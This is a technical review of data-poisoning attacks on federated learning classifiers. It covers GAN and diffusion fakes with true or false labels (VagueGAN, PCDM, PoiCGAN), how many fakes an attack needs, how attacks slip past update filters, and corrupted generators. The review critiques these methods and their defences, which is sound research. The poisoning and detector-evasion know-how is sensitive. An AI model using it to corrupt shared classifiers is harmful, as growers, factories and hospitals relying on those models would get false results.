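The defence also assumes that the server has trusted images. These must cover every class, be correctly labelled and resemble the clients' images, since retraining on unrepresentative images could make the model worse for some clients. Psychogyios and colleagues describe the clean set as half the size of "the clients' datasets", which could mean one client's dataset or all of them combined. With ten clients, half of one dataset would be about 230 images, including around 54 of leaves with blight. Half of the combined data would be about 2,300 images, enough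 to train a reasonable classifier without any clients.

A vineyard company could probably collect 230 labelled leaves. Collecting a similar set would be harder for a group of hospitals that uses federated learning because nobody may gather the scans in one place. A server with a trusted test set could also detect the targeted attack by measuring recall on each class, without first deciding to retrain. Psychogyios and colleagues leave defences that need no such data to future work. *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes one in which the server checks the clients' updates using synthetic images it generates.

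Two controls would have made the result easier to interpret. Training a new network on the clean images alone would have shown how much of the repaired model's accuracy came from the clients. Giving an unattacked model the same five extra rounds would have separated the effect of the repair from the ordinary benefit of more training.

### How many fakes did the attack need?

Psychogyios and colleagues do not give the number of fakes, but they say that a malicious client's total of real and generated images could not exceed an honest client's "by a large margin". Since all clients started with similar numbers of images, this suggests that the fakes were a modest addition.

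Under the flipping condition, an ideal classifier's predictions change only where fakes outnumber real images. This allows a calculation of what different numbers of fakes could do. The malicious clients, 30% of the total, held about 1,390 of the 4,639 images. The table shows the result of adding leaf-blight fakes labelled "healthy" to their datasets. The middle column assumes an ideal classifier and fakes in the most damaging places. The last column assumes that the fakes are perfect copies spread evenly over the class, and that the network memorises every label.

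| Growth of malicious datasets | Fakes | Most blight an ideal classifier could lose | Blight lost through memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 | 13% | 11% |
| 25% | 348 | 32% | 24% |
| 50% | 696 | 65% | 39% |
| 77% | 1,077 | 100% | 50% |

If the server set aside some images for testing, the number of fakes would shrink but the percentages would stay about the same.

The stated limit is hard to reconcile with the number of fakes an attacker would need to raise the error rate from 2.5% to 58%. Against an ideal classifier, the attacker would need at least 600, which would enlarge the malicious datasets by 43%. That assumes perfect placement, which a GAN with an FID of 160 is unlikely to achieve. If the fakes resembled the whole class evenly, the attacker would need more than 1,076. Against a memorising network, the attacker would need about 1,490, which would more than double the datasets.

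There may have been more fakes than the limit suggests. If not, the attack did more damage than expected from the pooled numbers, which can happen when a server averages separately trained models. On the malicious clients, even 348 fakes would outnumber the 323 real blight leaves, so these clients' models may classify most blighted leaves as healthy before the server averages them, giving them at least 30% of the weight. Tolpegin and colleagues' results for trousers and dresses suggest that this weight can be enough to cause errors in the averaged model, even for classes that are easy to tell apart.

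The weak classifier could also have contributed, because poisoning flips uncertain predictions first. The 2.5% error rate shows that the unattacked model usually classified blighted leaves correctly, but it doesn't measure how confident the model was.

### Would copies of real leaves have done as well?

The experiment gives good evidence that a model can learn to classify diseased leaves as healthy from mislabelled fake images alone, but it doesn't show that the attacker needed a GAN. An attacker who controlled the labels could have relabelled the 323 real images of blighted leaves on the malicious clients, which Psychogyios and colleagues did not test. They might reply that their attacker cannot alter existing images.

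But the rule against alterations doesn't forbid copying. The attacker has access to the real images of blighted leaves, since the GAN trains on them, and can add any images to the dataset. So the attacker could copy each image, flip or slightly rotate the copy, and add it with the label "healthy". This would take a few lines of code. The copies would be more realistic than any output of the GAN, and the attacker could make as many as they wanted by creating several versions of each image.

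A GAN might still do better than duplicates, because its images could fall between the real leaves in appearance. They could then affect how the classifier labels test images that don't closely resemble any of the 323. This would depend on how much variety the GAN had learned from such a small set. Duplicates might also be easier to find for anyone able to inspect a client's files. A run with rotated copies in place of the fakes would have shown whether the first effect matters.

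The experiments also don't show whether more realistic images do more damage. Psychogyios and colleagues had generators at several stages of training, from an FID of about 500 to about 160, but they report poisoning results only for the finished one. They could have tested the effect of realism by running the attack with the same number of fakes from each stage. If even the blurred early images had worked, the network would probably have been responding to something simple, such as brown patches on a green leaf. Under the flipping condition, images resembling no real leaf should have little effect, so pictures of pure noise labelled "healthy" would have been a useful control.

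All the results come from one dataset of 4,639 pictures and one small network, and Psychogyios and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs. The rise from 2.5% to 58% is too large to dismiss as chance. The difference between 58% and the 51% under robust aggregation is much less certain, especially as the figures in the abstract and the text differ by two points.

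## Deliberately imperfect fakes: VagueGAN, 2024, and PCDM, 2026

In the vine-leaf attack, the false label does the harm, and a realistic picture makes it more effective. VagueGAN and PCDM, two other attacks on federated learning, keep the labels correct and make the pictures deliberately poor. In the vineyard, a malicious client would train on murky pictures of diseased leaves labelled "diseased" and murky pictures of healthy leaves labelled "healthy". The attacker would be hoping that the classifier learned every class badly, rather than teaching it to call diseased leaves healthy.

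### VagueGAN and its suppression factor

The same group that compared label flipping with and without PoisonGAN's images developed VagueGAN. They first presented it at a conference in 2023 and added a defence in *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024). Sun and colleagues published the latest version in a journal in February 2026. (The similarly named *VAGUEGAN* (2025) describes a different attack, on image generators.)

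Each malicious client trains a GAN on its own images and then replaces all of them with generated ones. An image $x$ with the label $y$ becomes a fake $x^p$ with the same label $y$. The client then trains and sends updates like any other. The attack aims to lower accuracy in general, so it has no victim class and no false label.

Sun and colleagues added a suppression factor to the ordinary GAN objective, to hold down the discriminator's scores. It is meant to leave the generator with images that are close to real ones but still noisy. In support, they derive a relation between the density of the fakes, $q(x)$, and that of the real images, $p(x)$:

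$$q(x) = c\, p(x), \quad c < 1$$

This can't hold for every image, because any probability density must add up to one over all possible images. Since $p$ adds up to one, $c\,p$ adds up to $c$. With $c = 0.8$, the generator's density would add up to only 0.8.

The objective doesn't require noisy images either. The factor only rescales the discriminator's score, and a discriminator whose output scale isn't fixed can cancel that change. The objective is then the same as an ordinary GAN's, whose ideal solution has no noise.

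In practice, GAN training stops well short of the ideal solution, and a discriminator with suppressed scores may give the generator weaker corrections along the way. The generator's images could then be noisier than usual after the same amount of training. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the derivation and needs to be tested experimentally. An ordinary GAN stopped early might produce much the same images.

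### What the noisy fakes cost in accuracy

Sun and colleagues compared VagueGAN with label flipping and with adding noise directly to real images, which also leaves the labels correct. The table shows how far each attack lowered overall accuracy, in percentage points, when 30% of clients were malicious. It covers four of their five datasets and uses rounded figures from *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group.

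| Dataset | Spread of data | Heavy noise | Label flipping | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | uneven | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | even | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | uneven | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | even | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | uneven | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | even | 7.1 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | uneven | 10.4 | 12.0 | 18.3 |

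VagueGAN did the most damage in every row, but it also used far more poison than label flipping. The flipping clients relabelled a tenth of the classes, so if the data was spread evenly, only about 3% of all training images had a false label. VagueGAN replaced every image on the malicious clients, or 30% of the total. On CIFAR-10, about 1,500 relabelled images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and about 15,000 fakes lowered it by 4.4, so flipping did nearly eight times as much damage per image.

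Label flipping's 3.4-point drop in accuracy could also come entirely from the one relabelled class, as a 34-point drop in recall, while VagueGAN's 4.4-point drop may be spread over all ten. Sun and colleagues report overall accuracy, which makes VagueGAN's damage look worse than flipping's.

Correctly labelled fakes add no wrong labels to outnumber the right ones, so it isn't obvious why they should do any harm. Even randomly labelled noise was harmless in Rolnick and colleagues' tests, but it was added to a complete set of real images, whereas VagueGAN's malicious clients replace their real images with fakes. With 30% of clients malicious, CIFAR-100 is left with about 350 real images per class instead of 500. That loss alone could lower accuracy by several points, and by more on a hard dataset than on an easy one, which is the pattern in the table. A run in which the malicious clients dropped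 out would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the missing images.

A malicious client fits its model to noisy pictures, and the server then averages its parameters with those that honest clients fitted to clear pictures. Missing images can't be the whole explanation, since clients that simply dropped out would not disturb this average. The heavy-noise attack should disturb it too.

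VagueGAN's extra damage may come from fakes that don't show what their labels name. Each client had only about eight CIFAR-100 images per class, too few and too small for any GAN to learn what a class looks like. A vague "otter" might look as much like a seal or a beaver, in which case some of the fakes would be mislabelled by accident. If so, VagueGAN's largest effects come partly from mislabelling, which it was supposed to avoid.

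Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, tested VagueGAN outside image classification, on records of network traffic. Accuracy fell from 97% to 20% at a poison rate of 1% on one client in ten. However, their label-flipping results vary so erratically between poison rates that these figures deserve little weight.

### The trade-off between damage and stealth

Noisier images do more damage, but they also change the client's update more, which is the attacker's main risk of discovery in federated learning. Researchers usually measure this change by reducing the updates to a few numbers each with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the updates differ most, and then comparing the distances between them. Sun and colleagues found that VagueGAN could trade damage for stealth, since more faithful fakes lowered accuracy less but kept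 the update closer to those of honest clients.

Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted the condensed updates for several attacks. Updates from label-flipping clients lay well away from the honest ones, but VagueGAN's updates lay among the honest ones, where a filter that looks for distant updates would miss them. A likely reason is that noisy but correctly labelled images still move the model in roughly the right direction, whereas wrong labels move it in a direction that no honest client does.

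Some honest clients have noisy images too. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (2024) gives less weight to updates from clients whose pictures are blurred, out of focus or low in contrast because of poor equipment or conditions. A grower with a scratched lens could send updates much like those of a mild VagueGAN attacker. Telling them apart may not matter if the server only reduces the weight of both, since that would protect the model. It matters more if the server expels suspicious clients, because it could lose the only pictures from a particular region or kind of farm.

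### Updates that resemble each other too much

Filters usually flag clients that differ from the rest. Sun and colleagues designed their Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD) to also detect clients whose updates vary too little. The server keeps the models that each client sends over several rounds and examines how their parameters are distributed. A client that trains repeatedly on GAN images sends unusually similar updates, which MCD treats as evidence of poisoning. In plots by Sun, Chen and colleagues, VagueGAN's updates fell among those of honest clients but covered a much smaller area.

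Reusing the same images in every round can't alone explain the similarity, because honest clients do that too. The fakes probably vary less than real photographs. If the GAN has undergone mode collapse, random batches of its fakes are much alike and change the model in nearly the same way, while batches of real photographs produce more varied updates. If this is right, MCD detects a lack of variety in the training images, whatever its cause.

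Sun and colleagues report that MCD identified poisoned clients better than earlier methods, particularly clients that used GANs. In the later PCDM experiments, by some of the same researchers, MCD also did comparatively well against GAN images and added noise.

The evidence is still narrow. Sun and colleagues tested detection on Fashion-MNIST with 20 clients and evenly spread data, and did not report a false alarm rate. Evenly spread data makes detection easier because every honest client has a similar mixture of all ten classes, so their updates vary in a similar way. With uneven data, an honest client that held little except trousers might send very consistent updates. A detector that flags a large share of such clients is of limited use, even if it catches every attacker.

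### PCDM: poison from a diffusion model

PCDM (Poisoning-Oriented Conditional Diffusion Model), published in May 2026, replaces the GAN with a diffusion model to get more varied poison. As with VagueGAN, each malicious client trains the generator on its own data, keeps the original labels and replaces its real images with the fakes. The attacker can't directly alter the training procedure or the updates.

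Sun, Chen and colleagues changed an ordinary diffusion model in two ways. They mix a random "poisoning vector" into the image's features at each step, which disturbs the picture as it forms. They also use far fewer, larger steps, so the model removes the noise only roughly. The resulting images look noisy but keep the main features of the class. They vary more than VagueGAN's fakes because each starts from fresh random noise and diffusion models are less prone to mode collapse.

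Taking fewer steps also saves time. Training PCDM and generating 3,000 CIFAR-10 images took 211 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 1,445 for the ordinary diffusion model and 189 for VagueGAN. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack suits phones and other small devices, but they timed it on hardware that those devices don't have.

The abstract claims theoretical guarantees on the attack's performance, but the analysis doesn't provide them. It shows that the average of the poisoning vector shifts the generated images in one direction and that its spread makes them more varied. It doesn't bound how much accuracy a classifier loses by training on those images. One of the three properties in the analysis also conflicts with the method. It states that the vector has no effect on the stage that adds noise to real images, but the training formula adds the vector to each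 image before the noise.

### Did the diffusion model do more damage?

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested PCDM on four image datasets, with 5% to 30% of clients malicious. With evenly spread data and 30% of clients malicious, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on MNIST, 3.8 on Fashion-MNIST, 4.6 on CIFAR-10 and 18.4 on CIFAR-100. Each loss is slightly larger than VagueGAN's.

They describe PCDM as consistently more effective than earlier attacks, but in their own table accuracy was lower under PCDM than under VagueGAN in 25 of 32 comparisons, equal in two and higher in five. Four of those five were on CIFAR-100, where VagueGAN lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 points more than PCDM did. The average difference over all 32 was about a third of a point in PCDM's favour.

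Even this small advantage is doubtful, because the two sets of figures may come from different experiments. The PCDM paper describes a system of 100 clients, 20 of which train in each round, and states that all attacks used the same division of data and the same random seeds. The earlier VagueGAN experiments had 60 clients, ten of which trained in each round. Yet the PCDM paper's results for the older attacks, and for training without an attack, match the earlier figures to the first decimal place, which is unlikely if they came from new runs in a different system. If the older figures were carried over, the change of set-up could easily account for a gap of a third of a point.

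Another test used VRAI, a collection of vehicle photographs sorted into seven types. Accuracy again fell as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 30%, whichever aggregation rule the server used.

### PCDM against defences

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested eight methods of detecting malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST. Most worked well against label flipping, moderately against added noise and poorly against generated images. MCD, the defence built for VagueGAN, did not detect PCDM effectively. In the plots, PCDM's updates covered about the same area as honest clients' updates, so this failure fits the explanation that MCD responds to a lack of variety.

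They rank the detectors with a score out of 100, with 60 points for flagging attackers and 40 for not flagging honest clients. A detector that flagged every client would score 60, and one that flagged none would score 40, so a detector can get a middling score without being able to tell malicious clients from honest ones.

The tests of robust aggregation are easier to judge because they measure the accuracy of the final model. All of them used ResNet-18, a stronger network than the one in the main comparison. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several of the updates closest to each other instead of keeping one. SignGuard filters updates by their direction and size. LASA ignores the smallest changes in each update and then filters the rest layer by layer.

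| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.3% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 55.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| SignGuard | 89.9% | 85.3% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| LASA | 92.0% | 85.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

Multi-Krum lost almost no accuracy to the attack, but even without an attack it was less accurate than a plain average with 30% of clients malicious. SignGuard helped only slightly. LASA helped no more than SignGuard on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it cut the drop in accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.8. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that PCDM is a substantial threat to all the defences they tested, but this overstates its effect on LASA on CIFAR-100.

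The table also has no rows for other attacks. If label flipping or plain noise got past these rules just as easily, the result would be evidence of weak rules more than of a strong attack by PCDM. No aggregation rule can recover what the model would have learned from the malicious clients' missing real images, so even if the server excluded every malicious client, the model would probably be less accurate than it would have been without an attack.

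### Realism under right and wrong labels

PCDM's most informative experiment on realism compares it with an ordinary diffusion model, whose images are more faithful. Used as poison with correct labels, the faithful images had little effect. They caused some loss on CIFAR-100, which Sun, Chen and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data on each of the 100 clients, an average of five images per class. In a further test on Fashion-MNIST, longer training or finer diffusion steps made the fakes more realistic and harder to detect, but also less harmful.

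This is to be expected, because a perfect copy of a frog labelled "frog" is just another training image, while the same copy labelled "airplane" counts fully towards the flipping condition. A better generator therefore weakens an attack like PCDM and strengthens one like the attack on the vine leaves. Neither the VagueGAN paper nor the PCDM paper tested wrong labels on images at different levels of realism, which would have checked both claims with the same pictures.

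Poor image quality does not reliably make training data worse, however. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) cites work in which GANs given more varied random input produced more useful training sets, even though the individual pictures looked worse. Conversely, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) examines how realistic synthetic images can make poor training data when they cover too little of the real variety. When the labels are correct, fidelity and coverage both affect how much a classifier learns from the fakes. VagueGAN's images were probably weak in both, and PCDM's mainly in fidelity. This may be why PCDM's extra variety made it harder to detect but not much more damaging.

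The choice of labels also determines the kind of failure an attacker can cause. The vine-leaf attack made the classifier give most images of one class a chosen label. With the same share of malicious clients, 30%, VagueGAN and PCDM each lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's overall accuracy by between four and eight points, and their designers don't report which classes were affected. An attacker who wants diseased leaves to pass as healthy would gain little from either method.

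## PoiCGAN: a generator that learns the wrong labels, 2026

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, March 2026) goes back to wrong labels. In the vine-leaf attack, the attacker trained a GAN on blighted leaves and then labelled its output "healthy". *PoiCGAN* merges these two steps by training a conditional GAN on falsely labelled pictures, so that a request for the false label produces an image of the victim class. In the vineyard, the attacker would ask for a healthy leaf and get a blighted one. Liu and colleagues had factories and power companies in mind, which could use federated learning to train classifiers that inspect products and equipment.

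### Training on mismatched pairs

The discriminator of a conditional GAN judges pairs, each made up of an image and a label. PoiCGAN repeats four steps:

1. The attacker takes some real images from a malicious client and changes the label of every victim-class image to the false label. The other images keep their correct labels.
2. The generator receives random noise and the false label, and makes fakes.
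3. The discriminator learns to score all the pairs with real images as real, including the mislabelled ones, and to score the fakes as fake.
4. The generator makes new fakes and adjusts its parameters according to the discriminator's scores.

Write $x_v$ for a real image of the victim class, $f$ for the false label, and $x_o$ and $y_o$ for an image of another class and its correct label. The discriminator's loss is

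$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_o \mid y_o)] - \mathbb{E}[\log D(x_v \mid f)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid f) \mid f))]$$

The unusual middle term rewards the discriminator for accepting victim-class images under the false label, so the generator can score well by drawing the victim class. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) used mismatched pairs for the opposite purpose in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*. They trained their discriminator to score real pictures with the wrong captions as fake, which pushed the generator to match the caption.

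The trick has a sound theoretical basis. Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues explain in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) that an ordinary conditional GAN trained on wrong labels learns to reproduce the images that carried each label, including those from other classes. They treated this as a fault and designed a GAN that avoids it.

The same theory shows a small flaw in PoiCGAN. Some of the correctly labelled images are real examples of the class named by the false label. Victim-class images make up half of each batch, and the other classes share the rest. With six equally common classes, the discriminator therefore sees one real image of the false label's class for every five mislabelled ones. A perfect generator would copy that mixture, so a sixth of the images it produced for that label would be correctly labelled and harmless. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted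 Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, derive a similar mixture for conditional GANs when some clients flip labels.

So the difference from generating images first and relabelling them afterwards is smaller than it looks. The attacker requests images for only one label. Ideally, an ordinary GAN trained on the same mixture of pictures would make the same fakes, and the attacker could add the label at the end. Real GANs fall short of this ideal, so joint training could still help. Images of other classes might help the discriminator learn useful features when victim-class images are scarce. Images of the false label's class might also make some fakes look like a blend of the two classes, like pGAN's ambiguous digits.

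### A wrong sign in the generator's loss

Liu and colleagues state that the generator should deceive the discriminator, which means bringing its score for the fakes close to 1. The loss they give for the generator does the reverse:

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid f) \mid f))]$$

Training lowers this loss, which is 2.30 when the discriminator gives a fake a score of 0.9 and 0.11 when the score is 0.1. The generator would therefore learn to make images that the discriminator easily recognises as fake. The loss is also identical to the last term of the discriminator's loss, so both networks would be trained to lower the fakes' scores instead of competing.

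Goodfellow and colleagues gave two correct versions. The generator can minimise $\log(1 - D)$, without the minus sign, or maximise $\log D$, which gives it stronger corrections early in training. Liu and colleagues print the second version correctly in their introduction to conditional GANs, but use the wrong sign in both the PoiCGAN formula and the step-by-step algorithm. Their pictures looked more like the victim class as training went on, which would be hard to explain if the program had used the printed loss. The error is probably in the paper and not in the experiments, and the code they released should show which loss they used.

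### What "83.97% higher" means

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of industrial images.

| Dataset | Subject | Training images | Test images | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsPLAD-fault | faults on power lines | 2,250 | 146 | 88.4% |
| NEU-CLS | defects in steel surfaces | 1,260 | 540 | 94.4% |
| Kylberg | textures of materials | 3,920 | 560 | 99.2% |

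There were 20 clients, 40% of them malicious, and the server averaged updates from ten clients in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients began the attack in round 50 and trained only on poison from then on. They could also have magnified their updates, as PoisonGAN's attacker did, but they did not do so for the main results.

In the results, PoiCGAN's attack success rate averaged 83.97% over the three datasets. The abstract mistakenly describes the rate as "83.97% higher than baseline methods". Its lead over the baselines was between 15.57 and 30.8, apparently in percentage points, which would put their average success rates between about 53% and 68%.

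The abstract also states that accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. However, 8.87 percentage points is the average drop, from 94.0% without an attack to 85.13% with one, and not an upper limit. Accuracy on at least one dataset must have fallen by that much or more.

Some of this loss is unavoidable on NEU-CLS because each class makes up a sixth of the test images, so flipping 84% of one class lowers accuracy by up to 14 points. For Kylberg, Liu and colleagues list six classes in one place and 28 in another, and the number of images fits 28. With 28 classes, misclassifying every image in one class would lower accuracy by at most 3.6 points, but accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 90%, so the attack must have caused errors in other classes too. Liu and colleagues, however, attribute the attack's small side effects to errors that stay largely within the two chosen classes.

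The malicious clients' training data could explain such side effects. If these clients trained only on fakes, as the paper describes, all their images had the same label. A network trained this way learns to give that label to every image, and the honest clients' updates have to correct this. Part of the attack's success could come from this bias toward the false label rather than from the content of the images.

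### Did the fakes beat real images?

The attack by Tolpegin and colleagues, one of the three baselines, relabels real images. PoiCGAN's higher success rate is surprising, since its synthetic images can at best match real photographs. A difference in the number of mislabelled images may explain it.

NEU-CLS has 210 training images per class. If the clients held equal shares, the eight malicious clients had 84 images of the victim class and the honest clients had 126. Relabelling all 84 would give the false label to only 40% of the class, not a majority. Liu and colleagues don't report how many fakes they used, but if each malicious client replaced its 63 images with as many fakes, there were 504 fakes against the 126 correctly labelled images. Even if a sixth of the fakes didn't show the class the attacker needed, the flipping condition would be met more than three times over.

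This explanation assumes that the relabelling clients kept their other images, as in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues say they ran the baselines as the original papers described, unless they specified otherwise. But the baselines lowered accuracy by an average of more than 20 points, while misclassifying every image in one NEU-CLS class would lower it by only 17. When Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled dogs with the same share of malicious clients, overall accuracy fell by about four points. Either the small datasets made training unstable or the baselines differed from the originals in a way the paper doesn't mention.

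The other two baselines are poor matches for the task. In the first, Bhagoji and colleagues usually tried to make the model misclassify a single image. Their malicious client alternated between training for that error and training normally, to make its update look normal. The second is ADA, which Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022) designed in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis* for an attacker who wants a class misclassified but doesn't care which wrong label it gets. ADA also relabels real images, and its advantage is that it picks the false label whose class is closest to the victim class in the network's internal representation. It would lose that advantage if the false label were fixed, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they used a fixed label for ADA.

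They discuss PoisonGAN and VagueGAN but tested neither, so PoiCGAN's lead is over attacks that use no generated images at all.

### Better pictures, but not always better attacks

Liu and colleagues saved images from the generator after 100, 200, 300 and 400 rounds of training. They judged by eye that the fakes came steadily closer to the victim class. At each stage, the fake power-line faults looked best and the fake Kylberg textures looked worst. The team did not report FID or any other measure of quality.

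PoiCGAN also tested the attack on Kylberg with generators trained for different lengths of time. This is close to a test the vine-leaf experiments lacked, of false labels on fakes at several levels of realism. As the pictures improved, the attack success rate rose and then fell. It was 80% after 200 rounds, the setting used elsewhere in the paper. Overall accuracy mostly rose with longer generator training, so cruder fakes did more harm to the main task.

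The flipping condition predicts the rise, which is also some evidence against the idea that the false label alone makes the attack succeed. The fall is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that very realistic fakes amount to ordinary label flipping, which conflicts with what the model learns from honest clients. But the attack always creates this conflict, because it succeeds only when the model gives real victim-class images the false label.

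Loss of variety is another possible cause. If the classifier distinguished 28 textures and clients held equal shares, each malicious client had only about seven real images of the victim class, and all eight together had 56. A generator trained for a long time on so few images may produce near-copies of them. Chance could also be responsible. If there are 28 classes, Kylberg has 20 test images per class, so one image changes the success rate by five points. Liu and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

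In the tests with defences, the attack's success rate was lowest on the power-line images, which looked best, and highest on the Kylberg images, which looked worst. The networks, classes and defences also differed between datasets, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether more realistic images make stronger attacks.

### Three defences, one per dataset

Liu and colleagues paired each dataset with one of three defences, FLAME, RLR or Krum. FLAME groups similar updates, limits unusual ones and adds noise. RLR changes the learning rate in response to updates with an abnormal direction or size. The table gives attack success rates.

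| Dataset and defence | Relabelled real images | Bhagoji and colleagues' attack | ADA | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsPLAD-fault, FLAME | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% | 56.5% |
| NEU-CLS, RLR | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Kylberg, Krum | 15.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |

PoiCGAN did best in every row, with an average of 67%. But these percentages come from very few images. The power-line figures fit a test on 23 images, of which PoiCGAN flipped 13. The NEU-CLS figures fit a test on 20 images. Each class has 90 images in the test set, but 25% of 90 is not a whole number. With 20 images, a measured rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 89%. PoiCGAN's lead over ADA on NEU-CLS would be three images. Its leads on the other two datasets are too large to be explained by the small number of images.

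Krum was also tested with four malicious clients out of ten, one more than its guarantee covers. The Kylberg result therefore doesn't show that PoiCGAN defeats Krum under the conditions Krum was designed for.

Accuracy sometimes fell considerably under PoiCGAN in these tests. On NEU-CLS with RLR, it was 77.3%, the lowest of the four attacks and 17 points below the unattacked model. RLR itself may have caused some of that loss, but Liu and colleagues did not report how the defences performed without an attack.

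### Stealth without the label in view

Liu and colleagues write that even experienced observers would struggle to distinguish the fakes from real images by eye if they didn't have the labels. This is a strange condition for an inspection, because training images are stored with their labels. Anyone who opened a malicious client's dataset would find that every image had the same label and most showed something else. A layperson could see that a bird's nest labelled "rust" was mislabelled. Defects in steel are harder for a layperson to name, but a trained inspector or a classifier trained on clean images could compare each image with its label.

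In federated learning, an attack's stealth depends on how well its malicious updates blend in with honest ones. To measure this, Liu and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each client's model to two numbers. Their stealth score is the inverse of the distance between the average malicious model and the average honest one. On the power-line images, PoiCGAN scored 375 and the baselines scored between 58 and 67, so PoiCGAN's malicious models were more than five times closer to the honest ones.

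The score is better evidence of stealth than the pictures, but it doesn't account for how far the honest models lie from one another, so a distance that looks small could still be large compared with their normal variation. Two numbers also capture very little of a network with millions of parameters, all of which a filter can use. Liu and colleagues report the score for only one dataset.

A server could also notice the attack from the nine-point average drop in accuracy or, more easily, from recall on the victim class.

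### What would show that joint training helps

PoiCGAN's results could come from its joint training, from the large number of false labels, or from both. An ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its contribution, could separate the two causes. Liu and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients, the length of the generator's training and the size of the updates, but always kept the joint training.

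The most important comparison is with an ordinary GAN trained only on the malicious clients' victim-class images, with the attacker then mislabelling its output. For a fair comparison, both attacks should use the same clients and the same number of fakes. If PoiCGAN had a higher success rate, or the same success rate with less conspicuous updates, the advantage would come from joint training. In theory, PoiCGAN would probably do about as well or slightly worse, because some of its fakes are correctly labelled.

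Two controls missing from the vine-leaf experiments would be just as useful here: rotated copies of real images and pictures of pure noise. The noise would also show how much of the success comes from malicious clients that train on a single label. Each version would need several runs and all the available test images, with recall reported for every class, since a difference of a few images out of 20 is too small to show which version works better.

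## When the image generator or the automatic labeller is compromised

In PoiCGAN, the attacker owns the generator and chooses the label on every fake image. An attacker doesn't have to do either if the developer of the classifier relies on a generator or a labelling program that the attacker has corrupted, because the developer then mislabels the training images without knowing it.

The risk is growing because developers increasingly train classifiers on generated images. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) cites recent uses of diffusion models to make training data for pathology, dermatology, face recognition, factory inspection and traffic signs. In the usual procedure, which *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes, a developer prompts a ready-made diffusion model with the name of each class, discards poor pictures and mixes the rest with real ones.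 Each picture is labelled with the class the developer requested. If a grower requests 1,000 healthy vine leaves and 300 of the pictures show blight, the training set gains 300 diseased leaves labelled "healthy".

Some methods rely even more on the generator. *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) assumes that synthetic images "inherently carry accurate labels" from their prompts, and uses them as a reference to correct the labels of real photographs. If the generator is corrupted, this procedure could replace correct labels with false ones.

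### Flipped labels in a shared generator

Shah and Ghosh studied conditional GANs trained by federated learning. A malicious client puts the false label on its victim-class images and trains its copy of the GAN on them, and the server averages the clients' copies as usual. When a user asks the shared generator for an image with the false label, it sometimes produces an image of the victim class.

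Let $\alpha$ be the share of clients that are malicious, $p$ the share of their victim-class images that they relabel, and $r$ the extra weight that they give these images in training. Write $\pi_v$ for the victim class's share of the data and $\pi_f$ for the share of the class that the false label names. The attack adds $\Delta = \alpha p r \pi_v$ to the material that carries the false label. An ideal generator would learn the resulting mixture:

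$$\tilde{P}_f = (1-\beta)P_f + \beta P_v, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Delta}{\pi_f + \Delta}$$

Here $P_v$ and $P_f$ are the distributions of real images in the victim class and the false-label class, and $\beta$ is the share of the generator's images for the false label that are wrong. If the classes are equally common and a fifth of the clients relabel all their victim-class images, $\beta$ is 17%. If these clients also give the relabelled images five times the normal weight, $\beta$ is 50%.

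### Linear damage, quadratic deviation

Shah and Ghosh measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log(P(x)/Q(x))]$. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ becomes less likely to produce the images that $P$ produces. They proved two approximations for small $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_v\|\tilde{P}_f) \approx \mathrm{KL}(P_v\|P_f) - \beta\chi^2$$

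$$\mathrm{KL}(P_f\|\tilde{P}_f) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\chi^2$$

The number $\chi^2$ measures how different the two classes are. The first line shows that the output for the false label moves towards the victim class in proportion to $\beta$, which Shah and Ghosh call semantic damage. The second line shows how far that output has moved from what it should be, which someone monitoring the generator might measure. This grows with the square of $\beta$, so it stays small at first.

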